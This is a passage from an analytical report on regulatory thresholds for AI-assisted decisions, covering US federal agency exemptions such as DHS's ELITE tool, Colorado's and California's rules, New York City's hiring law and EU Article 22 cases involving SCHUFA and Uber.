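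Brookings researchers made a more informative comparison by matching more than 1,000 individual uses across the two years by agency and name. Of those that had a rights or safety label in 2024, 175 kept an equivalent label after the change of administration and 32 lost it. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the output was not a principal basis. They included nine Justice Department tools for law enforcement, some of which help triage threats at FBI field offices. Eight uses gained a label.

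A high-impact label does not guarantee that safeguards exist. AI Analytics found that only 16 of the 445 high-impact uses reported an established appeal process. That figure overstates the gap, because OMB required agencies to answer the questions about safeguards only for fully deployed uses. But Brookings found that even among deployed uses, over 85% lacked some of the required information. Agencies had to submit their inventories months before the April 2026 deadline for the safeguards, so some may have finished the work later.

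### Homeland Security and the ELITE tool

DHS relies heavily on the exemption. According to Hendrix, its 2025 inventory, published in January 2026, contains 238 uses: 55 high-impact, 134 not high-impact and 49 presumed high-impact but determined not to be. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), which includes only active uses, gives 51, 108 and 46. On either count, DHS exempted almost as many uses as it labelled high-impact, and it accounts for nearly half of the 110 exemptions across the government.

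The department was already interpreting the test narrowly under the Biden administration's memo. In its 2024 inventory, it decided that a border surveillance system that distinguishes people from animals and vehicles did not affect rights, because an agent reviews the output before acting. Just Security objected that the system's whole purpose is to start a chain of events that ends in people's detention. Seeing a person in the image gives the agent her own reason to respond, but she would probably not have looked at it without the alert, so her review does not make the AI unimportant.

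*Just Security* then argued that DHS should treat any AI use in immigration as affecting rights. That rule would be simple to administer, but DHS would no longer try to separate important outputs from trivial ones. A tool that formats immigration forms would need the same safeguards as one that predicts who will abscond.

The most controversial exemption in the 2025 inventory is for ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that helps ICE officers find people. According to DHS's inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, the tool uses large language models to extract addresses from records such as warrants and rap sheets. It produces "enriched leads" that include the addresses. Officers decide which leads they can act on and share them across offices to coordinate enforcement.

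DHS gives three reasons for treating ELITE as not high-impact. It says that the outputs are only "normalized address data", that officers review and validate them before deciding what to do, and that enforcement decisions rest on a full investigation that includes human analysis. The second reason is not enough on its own, because under M-25-21 an AI use can be high-impact even with human oversight.

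Critics describe ELITE as a more powerful tool. Hendrix cites 404 Media, which obtained ELITE's user guide and reported that the tool shows potential deportation targets on a map, with a dossier on each person and a confidence score for the person's address, and that agents can use it to choose neighbourhoods for raids. Hendrix finds it implausible that such a tool does not significantly affect rights. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* adds that relying on confidence scores raises legal questions about warrants and probable cause. Varoon Mathur, a former OMB adviser on AI, told FedScoop that the inventory's risk classifications were "jarring to see".

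This disagreement may be partly about which functions count as AI. M-25-21 covers only the functions of a system that rely on AI. If the language models only copy addresses out of documents, the map and the confidence scores could be ordinary software, in which case DHS would not have to consider their effects. The inventory entry mentions neither the map nor the scores, so it is impossible to tell whether they rely on AI.

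The exemption is debatable even on DHS's own description. An address has little bearing on whether someone can be deported, but it is a clear reason to send officers to a particular home, and the memo covers "actions" as well as decisions. A wrong address could send officers to a stranger's home. The best defence is that an officer confirms the address against the original warrant, so the justification is the warrant. OPM's reasoning would support DHS if this happens every time, but the entry does not specify what validation involves or how often officers reject a lead.

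DHS published a justification for ELITE because it accepted that the tool fell into a category presumed to be high-impact. DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* describes another language-model tool, which summarises tips from the public and helps staff act faster on those in urgent categories. DHS labelled this tool "not high-impact" without having to rebut a presumption. M-25-21 requires a written determination only for tools in the listed categories, so a decision that a tool falls outside them can receive less scrutiny than a rebuttal.

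### Child-welfare tools at Health and Human Services

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reported 447 uses, more than any other agency, and labelled two of them high-impact, neither of which was fully deployed. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which also runs many health programmes, labelled 215 of its 367 uses high-impact. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reports that HHS placed 13 others in the presumed-but-exempt group, including two that handle information about migrant children.

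One of these tools, also from Palantir, processes notices about children whom border officers have separated from their parents. The notices arrive as free text and sometimes lack required details, such as information about the parent. The AI extracts the details so that staff can see which are missing and follow up. HHS labelled the tool "safety-impacting" in 2024. In 2025 it determined that the tool was "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" and that the outputs were not a principal basis for any significant decision.

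The other tool handles reports about the safety of children who have left the department's care. Staff receive hundreds of these a day and have a backlog. The tool's 2025 inventory entry describes only extracting data and checking that forms are complete. A very similar 2024 entry, under a different title, covered an AI tool that would also recommend which reports to handle first, and HHS labelled that one safety-impacting.

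If HHS removed the tool's recommendations about priority, the new classification may well be right, because extracting a name from a form is a much smaller role than setting the order in which caseworkers read reports. If the tool still affects that order, it could determine how long a child in danger waits for help, even if a person eventually reads every report. It is unclear from the inventory whether HHS removed the function or only its description. HHS did not answer *FedScoop*'s questions.

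Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, questioned whether the department's interpretation was "faithful" or "opportunistic", and noted that its justifications were only two sentences long. Cody Venzke of the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, also said that outsiders cannot check agencies' analyses because agencies do not publish full descriptions of them.

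The main limitation of the federal data is that the determinations are too brief for anyone outside the agencies to tell which of the 110 exemptions are right. To judge an exemption, an outsider would need to know what the official sees besides the AI output, whether she opens the source records, and how often she reaches a different result. The published justifications for ELITE and the child-welfare tools mostly state the conclusion without supporting it. Some exemptions are probably sound. NASA told FedScoop that it had first identified three uses as potentially high-impact and then found that they did not meet the criteria, which is plausible for an agency whose AI is mostly still in research.

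HHS also has a tool that was not even presumed to be high-impact. It would use generative AI to read scholarship applicants' essays and "do the first cut at scoring". HHS had labeled it rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024. The 2024 memo's list of uses presumed to have such impacts included eligibility for student aid, but the 2025 list has no education category, which might explain the change. The definition of high-impact AI still covers access to education, so HHS should have considered whether the scores would be a principal basis for awarding scholarships.

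### Reclassifications in July 2026

DHS published a revised inventory in July 2026, three months after the deadline for adopting the minimum practices. It filled in most of the missing information about safeguards. It also changed several labels, as FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes.

Two tools moved from the high-impact group to the presumed-but-exempt group. One is a database that immigration officers use when screening visa applications, and it includes facial recognition to detect fraud. DHS said the database works as an advanced search function and that its outputs are not a principal basis for any decision. A search result can be decisive, especially if a facial match suggests fraud, but DHS at least gave a reason that others can dispute.

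The other was a mobile identity tool for travellers at Customs and Border Protection. DHS gave no reason for changing the tool's label and deleted the information it had previously published about safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology called this possibly "the most troubling entry in the set" and observed that a file "gets thinner" as soon as DHS decides a system is less risky than it first thought. The agency may still have the safeguards in place, since the inventory includes only what it chose to report, but the public now has less information about the tool when an explanation would be most useful.

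DHS made one change in the other direction, reclassifying a Transportation Security Administration screening tool as high-impact. It published details of its risk management but said an appeal process was not applicable. Bowman thought this showed that reclassification can work, but he questioned the lack of an appeal because an error could stop someone from travelling or lead to their detention.

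Some tools stopped being subject to the full requirements without a change in their impact label. ICE moved its licence-plate tracking tool from deployed back to pilot status, which can exempt it from the minimum practices, even though DHS had reported that the tool became operational in September 2025. ICE gave no reason for the move and removed the entries on safeguards, which were all marked "in progress". It also retired the Hurricane Score and a résumé-screening tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score job candidates.

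ICE labelled the résumé tool high-impact when it started using the tool in January. An agency that adopted a similar tool today could try to avoid that label under OPM's memo, which came out a month after the tool's retirement was announced. The agency would have to show that an official can trace each score to the scoring plan and the candidate's answers, and actually checks them before certifying the result.

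## Other US thresholds: Colorado, California and New York City

OMB's test binds only federal agencies. For private employers, lenders and landlords, coverage depends on state and local law, and none of the thresholds in Colorado, California and New York City uses the phrase "principal basis". New York City has enforced its hiring law since July 2023. Duties under Colorado's 2026 act and California's privacy rules begin on January 1, 2027. In all three places, regulators have adopted or proposed a narrower test than an earlier text suggested. The New York City and Colorado tests come close to covering only decisions in which the AI output was the main ground.

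### From "substantial factor" to "materially influence"

Colorado's 2024 law, Senate Bill 24-205, applied to AI systems that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in making one, whether or not a person reviewed the output. A substantial factor was AI output that assisted in the decision and could alter its outcome. This included any prediction or recommendation about a consumer that served as "a basis" for the decision. If a bank's loan officers read an AI score alongside payslips, the law would have covered the bank even if the score never changed anyone's mind, because it could have.

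The 2024 law never took effect. Legislators postponed it, and on May 14, 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which replaced it. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules* calls the new framework "decidedly narrower" because it drops the duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments and the risk-management programmes. So a deployer that crosses the new threshold has less to do than under the old one.

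The 2026 act starts from a broad category, "automated decision-making technology". This means technology that processes personal data and computes an output that someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The act then covers such technology only if a deployer uses it to "materially influence" a consequential decision, which has two requirements:

- The output must be "a non-de minimis factor" in the decision, which in ordinary legal usage means more than a trivial one.
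- The output must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise "meaningfully altering" how someone makes the decision.

Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count. The Colorado General Assembly also excluded some activities regardless of how much the AI contributes, including those related to fraud-prevention technology. A lender that refuses an applicant solely because its AI fraud software flagged her could therefore argue that the act does not apply.

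### Whether the new Colorado test is broader or narrower

Lawyers have reached opposite conclusions about the change. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests the new test may lower the threshold, because "substantial factor" probably set a higher bar than "non-de minimis". Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, which discusses the proposal that introduced the new test, describes the new test as the higher bar because it requires an actual effect on the outcome.

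Goodwin and Mondaq's article disagree mostly because Goodwin compares the two labels and Mondaq's article compares the definitions. In ordinary English, a substantial factor matters more than one that is merely not trivial. But the 2024 law gave "substantial factor" a much weaker meaning than its ordinary one, and a court would have applied the definition. So Mondaq's comparison seems the better guide to how much influence each law requires.

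It is less clear how much narrower the new test is in practice. Suppose a loan officer reads an AI score that recommends refusal, but the applicant's income is so low that she would have refused him anyway. The 2024 law would have covered this decision. Under the 2026 act, the bank can argue that the score did not affect the outcome, because the officer would have refused the loan without it. A consumer advocate can reply that the act lists "scoring" and "recommending" as ways of affecting an outcome, so a score the officer used counts as affecting it. If courts accept this reply, the requirement that AI affect the outcome will exclude very little.

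Some of the commentary concerns other changes. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* argues that the shift from "high-risk AI systems" to "automated decision-making technology" broadens the law. This is plausible because a fixed scoring formula that nobody would call AI can now qualify, but the change concerns the type of technology, not its influence. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) stresses that the new law focuses on transparency and consumer rights. The new law could therefore cover more of a company's software but require less of the company in each case.

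The new test also creates a timing problem. A deployer must give notice before it uses the technology to influence a decision, but it can't know whether an output affected the outcome until someone has decided, so it must predict how its staff will use the output. This is a minor problem for the notice, because the act lets a deployer post a prominent public one. The test matters more after an adverse outcome, when the deployer must explain the AI's role to the individual. A cautious company might post the general notice everywhere and save its legal arguments for the individual explanations.

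### Colorado's two draft standards

The act lets the attorney general clarify "materially influence" through presumptions, examples and objective indicators. Industry groups asked for a narrow reading before his office had drafted anything. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, pointed out that the act does not define "non-de minimis" and asked for a standard based on meaningful human involvement. NetChoice, a technology trade association, wanted the test to require "substantial, actual reliance". The trade association CCIA (2026) complained that Colorado had set a "significantly lower threshold" than California.

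In August 2026 the Colorado attorney general's office published draft rules and asked the public to choose between two definitions of a de minimis factor. The table summarises the options in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026).

| | "Trifling" standard (Standard 1) | "Substantial" standard (Standard 2) |
|---|---|---|
| An output is de minimis if | it has only a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" impact on the outcome | it is not a substantial factor in the decision |
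| If other factors mattered more | that alone does not make the output de minimis | the output may be de minimis if they played a "significantly larger role" |
| Evidence a deployer can use | the decision-maker recorded a judgement before the output was available, never viewed the output, or decided against it; a documented cut-off settled the case; other proof of independent judgement | the decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information, the outcome fits that information, and she had the authority and the subject knowledge to decide |

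Under both options, the department would presume that an output materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the individual and was consistent with the outcome, and if the decision-maker either reviewed it or saw only what it had screened. The deployer could rebut the presumption with evidence. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* gives the example of a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top. The screening condition extends the presumption to applicants whose files the software kept from the recruiter.

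The two standards differ in what the deployer has to prove. If a loan officer writes down her decision before she opens the AI score and does not change it afterwards, the score cannot have influenced her. This is the first example of rebuttal evidence listed in the "trifling" standard. Under the "substantial" standard, the deployer must instead show that she looked at enough other material and was qualified to judge it. She could meet those conditions and still have followed the score. OPM's advice on federal hiring has the same weakness.

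The "trifling" standard is also flawed, because one of its examples of rebuttal evidence is that the decision-maker did not view the output. That makes sense if the score was filed and never opened. But if the software used the score to remove applications before the decision-maker saw them, not viewing the score doesn't show that it was unimportant. The draft says only that such evidence is relevant, so the department could give it little weight in a screening case.

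Law firms expected the choice of standard to affect how much the act covers. The privacy law blog Byte Back (2026) judged that, given how companies work today, it would be easier to claim that a technology falls outside the act under the "substantial" standard. The employment law firm Ogletree called the "trifling" standard the lower threshold, meaning it would cover more. SIFMA's *Comments on the Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026) backed the "substantial" standard.

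Both versions also define an "inference" to include any opinion, characterisation or "non-objective conclusion" that the technology produces. The act excludes tools that only summarise, and this definition helps a little in identifying them. A summary that gives an applicant's experience as six years contains no opinion, but if it calls her experience "thin", an employer would have trouble arguing that the tool was only summarising, because "thin" is a characterisation.

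### The October draft and its critics

The department chose the "substantial" standard in an interim draft dated October 6, 2026. The presumption is now in Rule 6.1, and the definition of a de minimis factor is in Rule 2.2. A deployer can rebut the presumption by showing independent review of substantial information, a consistently applied hard cut-off, or other evidence from the time of the decision. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) gives the response of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation.

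This choice brings Colorado closer to a "principal basis" test than the act's wording suggests. The act covers any factor that is more than de minimis, but under the draft an output can count as de minimis because other factors weighed much more. How much closer Colorado comes depends on whether the output is compared with the other factors one at a time or together, which the August wording leaves unclear. If a landlord gives an AI score 40% of the weight in a decision, income 30% and rental history 30%, the score outweighs each of the other factors. But together they have 60%, and the landlord could argue that they played a significantly larger role. The joint comparison seems to fit the August draft better, because the draft contrasts the output with "the other information" as a whole. On that reading, the most heavily weighted factor in a decision might count as de minimis, and a court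 could well find that this goes beyond what the term can mean.

The Chamber supported the choice of standard but objected to the presumption. Crenshaw argues that treating an output as influential because it was "consistent with the outcome" confuses correlation with causation. The presumption applies even when a trained reviewer agrees with the tool for her own reasons, so the rule "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". The Chamber adds that the presumption weakens the incentive to have people review outputs, and that the act separately requires an effect on the outcome.

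Agreement between a tool and a reviewer does not prove that the tool influenced the decision. If both are right 95% of the time on yes-or-no decisions, they will agree in at least 90% of cases even if neither influences the other. A tool can also influence a decision that differs from its recommendation. For example, a lender might approve a loan despite a recommendation to refuse it, but charge the applicant more because of that recommendation. The lender could then argue that the output was not consistent with the outcome.

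However, a presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and here the deployer is the only party that has any. An applicant cannot find out what the reviewer read or in what order. To rebut the presumption, a company can have reviewers record a view before they see the tool's output, at least in a sample of cases. That takes time, and the Chamber is right that companies with accurate tools will need evidence for most of their decisions. But without the presumption, the department would have to prove what went on in a reviewer's mind.

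The Chamber would replace the consistency condition with requirements that the reviewer have authority, understand the subject, independently review relevant information and be able to reject the result. Only the independent review concerns what she did in the case. The Chamber also wants the rules to confirm that the act does not cover tools that apply fixed human criteria, such as eligibility cut-offs. This exclusion is reasonable for a rule that applicants must hold a licence, but it would be a mistake for a rule that rejects everyone whom a model scores below 60, because the model still determines who falls below the fixed cut-off.

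The consumer groups EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, which advocates for children, called the draft rules a positive step in their October comments but said that some provisions would help deployers evade their responsibilities. EPIC's counsel, Kara Williams, testified on October 26 that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". The criticism applies well to the "substantial" standard, because a company can meet much of that standard by giving qualified staff a full file, whether or not they use it.

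In its August notice, the department also asked which company should owe applicants an explanation when a staffing agency runs the screening software and passes only a few names to the employer. The employer's manager may not know that software rejected anyone, and the agency does not make the final hiring decision. Unless the rules specify who is responsible, each company could reasonably claim that the duty belongs to the other.

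### The lawsuit and the timetable in Colorado

The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 law in April 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement is suspended as a result. The suspension has had little practical effect so far because duties under the new act have not begun. It is unclear whether the suspension will last into 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the act to take effect on January 1 unless the lawsuit delays it, and the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page gives that date without qualification.

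The attorney general must adopt final rules by the same date. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that they were still in draft at the hearing on October 26, where business groups complained about the short time to comply. In its cover letter, as Crenshaw quotes it, the department promises to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The Chamber wants at least twelve months instead, because a statement of policy does not bind the attorney general later. The promise could matter as much for coverage as the definition does, because a company that wrongly but sincerely decides it is outside the act has not committed an intentional violation and so may face little risk in the first year.

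### How California's test shrank

California's privacy rules apply only when technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, so they don't cover decisions with adequate human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls this threshold "a relatively high bar" and describes California's and Colorado's thresholds as vastly different. If a bank's loan officers review every AI score in the way the regulator requires, California's rules don't apply to the bank. To be exempt in Colorado, the same bank would have to show that the scores were de minimis or had no effect on the outcome.

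California's regulator began with a much broader test. Its late 2023 draft covered technology that "facilitates" human decision-making, which could include almost any software that a decision-maker consults. The November 2024 draft, released for formal comment, covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, meaning that its output is a key factor in the decision, such as a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor. This was close to the federal "a principal basis" test, since an output could qualify even if a person reviewed it attentively. In May 2025 the agency removed the language about facilitating human decisions and kept only the language about replacing them, and the final rules do the same.

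The notice that businesses must give before they use the technology may reflect part of the broader approach. According to Zweifel-Keegan, businesses must describe in it whether the output is the sole factor and what part a human plays. But the rules apply only where human involvement is absent or inadequate, so a business that answers accurately will have to describe either no reviewer or one who falls short of the regulator's standard. If a business describes a well-informed reviewer with real authority, that is a reason to think it didn't have to give the notice.

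The news organisation CalMatters reported in May 2025 that the agency's staff expected that year's revision to cut businesses' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million. About 90% of the businesses covered by the earlier draft would no longer have to comply. These estimates do not measure the effect of the threshold alone, because the revision also dropped behavioural advertising and some kinds of profiling from the rules. Either change could have released many companies that make no consequential decisions with AI. The figures are also forecasts, made before any business had to decide whether its reviewers were good enough.

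The saving may also be smaller than it looks, because a company that stays outside the rules by having people review its outputs has to pay and train them.

The two states' rules also differ in ways unrelated to AI's role. California's rules apply only to businesses above certain sizes, such as those with roughly $28 million in annual revenue or with personal data on 100,000 consumers or households. Colorado's act has no such limit and includes nonprofits. It also covers decisions about price and other terms that seriously restrict access, while California's rules cover only decisions to provide or deny a service. A small landlord who uses a tenant-scoring tool might therefore have duties in Colorado but not in California, even if he never looks at an application.

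### New York City's weighting rule

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021, covers automated tools that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. An employer that uses one must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates beforehand. The law applies if the employer uses the tool's score, classification or recommendation to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The word "assist" suggests the law covers many tools even when a person makes the final decision.

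The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined the phrase more narrowly in a 2023 rule. A tool substantially assists or replaces discretion only if the employer does one of three things:

- relies solely on the output, with no other factors
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a human's decision

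The second condition is effectively a test of whether the AI score is "the principal basis" for a decision, rather than "a principal basis". If an employer gives the score 40% of the weight, an interview 30% and experience 30%, the law applies. If the weights are 30%, 35% and 35%, it does not, though the score will still decide many close cases. The law also does not apply if the score and the interview get 50% each, because neither outweighs the other.

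Few recruiters assign numerical weights. A recruiter who glances at a score and then reads a résumé may not know which mattered more, so the employer can usually give the answer that suits it. The test is clearer at the screening stage, because if software alone selects which applications a recruiter opens, the employer has relied solely on its output for the applications nobody opens, even if people choose among the finalists.

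### What compliance studies found in New York

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, is the best-known study of the law and dates from its first year. Its 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents and recorded how easily a job applicant could find and use them. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

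These percentages are not compliance rates, because an employer with no posted audit may be breaking the law, may not use an automated tool, or may have decided that its tool does not substantially assist its recruiters. The researchers called this "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell from a missing audit whether an employer has violated the law. The 18 audits would mean 45% compliance if 40 of the 391 employers had covered tools, but 6% if 300 did.

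The published audits may also overrepresent favorable results. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in US discrimination cases. An impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, so a low ratio suggests that the tool disadvantages the first group. The tools may have treated groups that evenly, but an employer that disliked its audit result also had a reason to reconsider whether the law covered its tool. The researchers suggested that this discretion might explain the high ratios.

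*Auditing Work* (2024), a related study by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, found through interviews with 16 experts and practitioners that the law's unclear definitions had left auditors, vendors and employers to work out in practice what it covered. Since those companies pay for the audits or sell the tools, they were unlikely to read the law broadly.

The New York State Comptroller's office, which had better access, published an audit in December 2025, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*. It found that the city relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about these tools between July 2023 and June 2025. Complaints are a poor measure of compliance when candidates may never have received a notice. People who tried to complain might also have failed, since 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's information line did not reach the right department.

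The state auditors also rechecked 32 companies that the city had reviewed. City officials had found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential ones. Since the employers and the law were the same, much of the apparent compliance seems to have come from how city officials checked. However, the auditors' cases were only potential violations, and some of those employers might have had a good argument that the rule did not cover their tools. The city agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations, which could make enforcement less dependent on complaints.

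New York's experience shows why Colorado's presumption may matter more than its exact definition of a de minimis factor. A New York employer can decide that its recruiters give more weight to interviews, post nothing, and leave the city to prove otherwise. Under Colorado's draft, a company whose decisions match its software's recommendations would need evidence to support the same claim. The act's record-keeping duty applies only to deployers it covers, but the presumption gives others a reason to keep records too, because they could lose an enforcement case without that evidence. California's definition has no comparable presumption, so a business there has less reason to keep such records.

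## European and British rules on solely automated decisions

California's test is close to one the European Union has applied since 2018. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

### What Article 22 prohibits

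The EU's Court of Justice treats Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition, although its text describes a right. A decision can therefore be unlawful even if nobody objects to it. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, connects the rule with human dignity because it protects people from becoming "the mere object of a machine decision".

There are three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It must also tell people that it makes automated decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic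 involved". Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

The rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so read literally, it would not apply if a clerk pressed a key to confirm each refusal. A business would also gain more from adding that clerk in the EU, where it would avoid a prohibition, than in California, where it would mainly avoid notices and other procedures.

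Europe's data protection authorities rejected the literal reading in joint guidelines finalised in 2018. Under the guidelines, organisations cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles with no real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The involvement must be more than a "token gesture" and must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. A decision is not solely automated if a person reviews the software's recommendation and takes other factors into account.

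The guidelines do not bind courts, and they leave many questions unanswered. For example, a loan officer who glances at a payslip before following the score has in some sense taken another factor into account, but it is unclear whether that is enough to make the human involvement meaningful.

### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a private German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to lenders and other clients. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed, and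 a court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice (CJEU) whether the score itself could be an automated decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score can itself be a "decision" under Article 22 of the GDPR if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to sign a contract with the person. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that two elements of Article 22 were not in dispute: refusing credit is serious enough for the article to apply, and software produces the scores. It was less obvious that a score is a "decision".

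The judges gave two main reasons. First, the concept of a decision is broad enough to include the result of a calculation, and the score played "a determining role" in the bank's refusal. The German court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. Second, if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have decided nothing and would not have to explain its scoring. The bank could not explain it either, because it generally does not know how SCHUFA arrives at a score. The judges saw a risk that companies could circumvent Article 22 by dividing the work in this way.

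The ruling makes the European threshold broader than the word "solely" suggests. Because the score counts as the decision, the "solely automated" condition applies to SCHUFA's calculation of it, which involves no person. The loan officer's role matters only as evidence of how strongly the bank relies on the score. Her signature on every refusal would not help SCHUFA if she nearly always followed the score. In effect, the test is now close to the US government's "a principal basis", at least for scores that one company sells to another.

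The ruling's scope is less clear. The judges gave no figure for "strongly", and they took the finding about "almost all cases" from the German court. High agreement between scores and refusals does not prove reliance, as US business groups argue about Colorado's presumption. The judges also stressed that three parties were involved. If a bank builds its own scoring model and its officers follow it, the bank can explain the model, so the gap in protection does not arise in the same form. The judgment does not settle whether Article 22 covers that case, but the broad reading of "decision" should still apply, and it would be odd if a bank could avoid Article 22 by bringing the scoring in-house.

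It also puts the burden on a company that doesn't control how others use its product. Whether a SCHUFA score is a prohibited decision or only information can depend on whether the bank that receives it always follows it. SCHUFA could ask its clients to promise not to rely on the score too heavily, but it would have trouble checking whether they kept that promise.

The ruling left the German court to decide whether national law validly authorises credit scoring, and did not itself ban the practice. The German court had already said it seriously doubted that the authorisation was valid.

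In February 2025 the CJEU added to the duties of companies covered by Article 22, in a case about the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a customer a cheap mobile contract because of the assessor's automated assessment. The court held that a person can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula is not enough. SCHUFA's original answer to the woman in Hesse would probably not have met this standard. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

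### What Uber could show about its reviewers

Eight months before the SCHUFA ruling, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The court examined the role of the people who were supposed to check the software. In one case, Uber had permanently closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud.

According to Uber, its software flagged possible fraud using dozens of rules, and a specialised team then investigated. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, a law firm's summary of the first ruling, explains that two members of the team had to agree before Uber closed an account. The district court accepted this description and concluded that there had been "meaningful human intervention".

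The appeal judges concluded that Uber's human review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation quoted by Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers. The three account closures were therefore solely automated and unlawful. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions, and that the judges saw no sign that it had contacted three of the drivers or let them give their side. TaxiPoint, a trade news site, adds that Uber had not made its reviewers' qualifications clear. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary, there were also no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account.

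The fourth driver lost on this point. The court found real human intervention plausible enough because Uber stated, and nobody disputed, that it had interviewed the driver before closing the account.

The court found only that Uber had failed to show that its reviewers in Kraków did more than rubber-stamp the software's findings. Putting the burden of proof on the company seems right, because a driver cannot know what happened in that office. It partly solves the problem that outsiders cannot see a review, and it rewards companies that keep records of individual cases. But an interview is imperfect evidence of meaningful review, because an employee can listen to a driver and still do what the software recommended.

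The drivers did not get their explanations immediately after winning the case. *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, a record of the dispute by the EU agency Eurofound, includes a further ruling against Uber in October 2023, with a penalty of €584,000.

In the Ola case, drivers sought information about the company's systems, including what WageIndicator describes as a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile". The court treated fraud scoring itself as automated decision-making, much as the CJEU later did with credit scoring.

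### The 2026 fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority applied Article 22 to Uber and fined it €824,990,000. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found that Uber's systems had temporarily blocked drivers who were suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and had permanently blocked drivers whose ratings stayed low. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about this. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French regulator that received the complaints, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention".

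Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never permanently closed those accounts without human review, as Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It denies ever having automated permanent deactivation, and it considers the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes fraud suspensions and other years.

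Uber and the authority disagree about what happened when accounts were permanently closed over ratings, and the courts will probably have to examine records of individual cases, as in Amsterdam. For temporary suspensions, Uber seems to accept that software acted first. If the authority is right, each suspension is a separate decision, and a human review days later does not take it outside Article 22. This reading is sensible for drivers, who earn nothing while their accounts are blocked. It also means that a company has to check every stage of a process for automated decisions, even if a person always makes the final one.

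WIE International, a foundation suing Uber in the Netherlands, goes further, arguing that Uber breaches Article 22 whenever its software sets a driver's pay for a ride or chooses which driver gets the ride. Uber could hardly have a person review every fare, so human involvement is not a realistic defence. It would do better to argue that a single fare is not significant enough for Article 22 to apply, or that the automation is necessary for its contracts with drivers.

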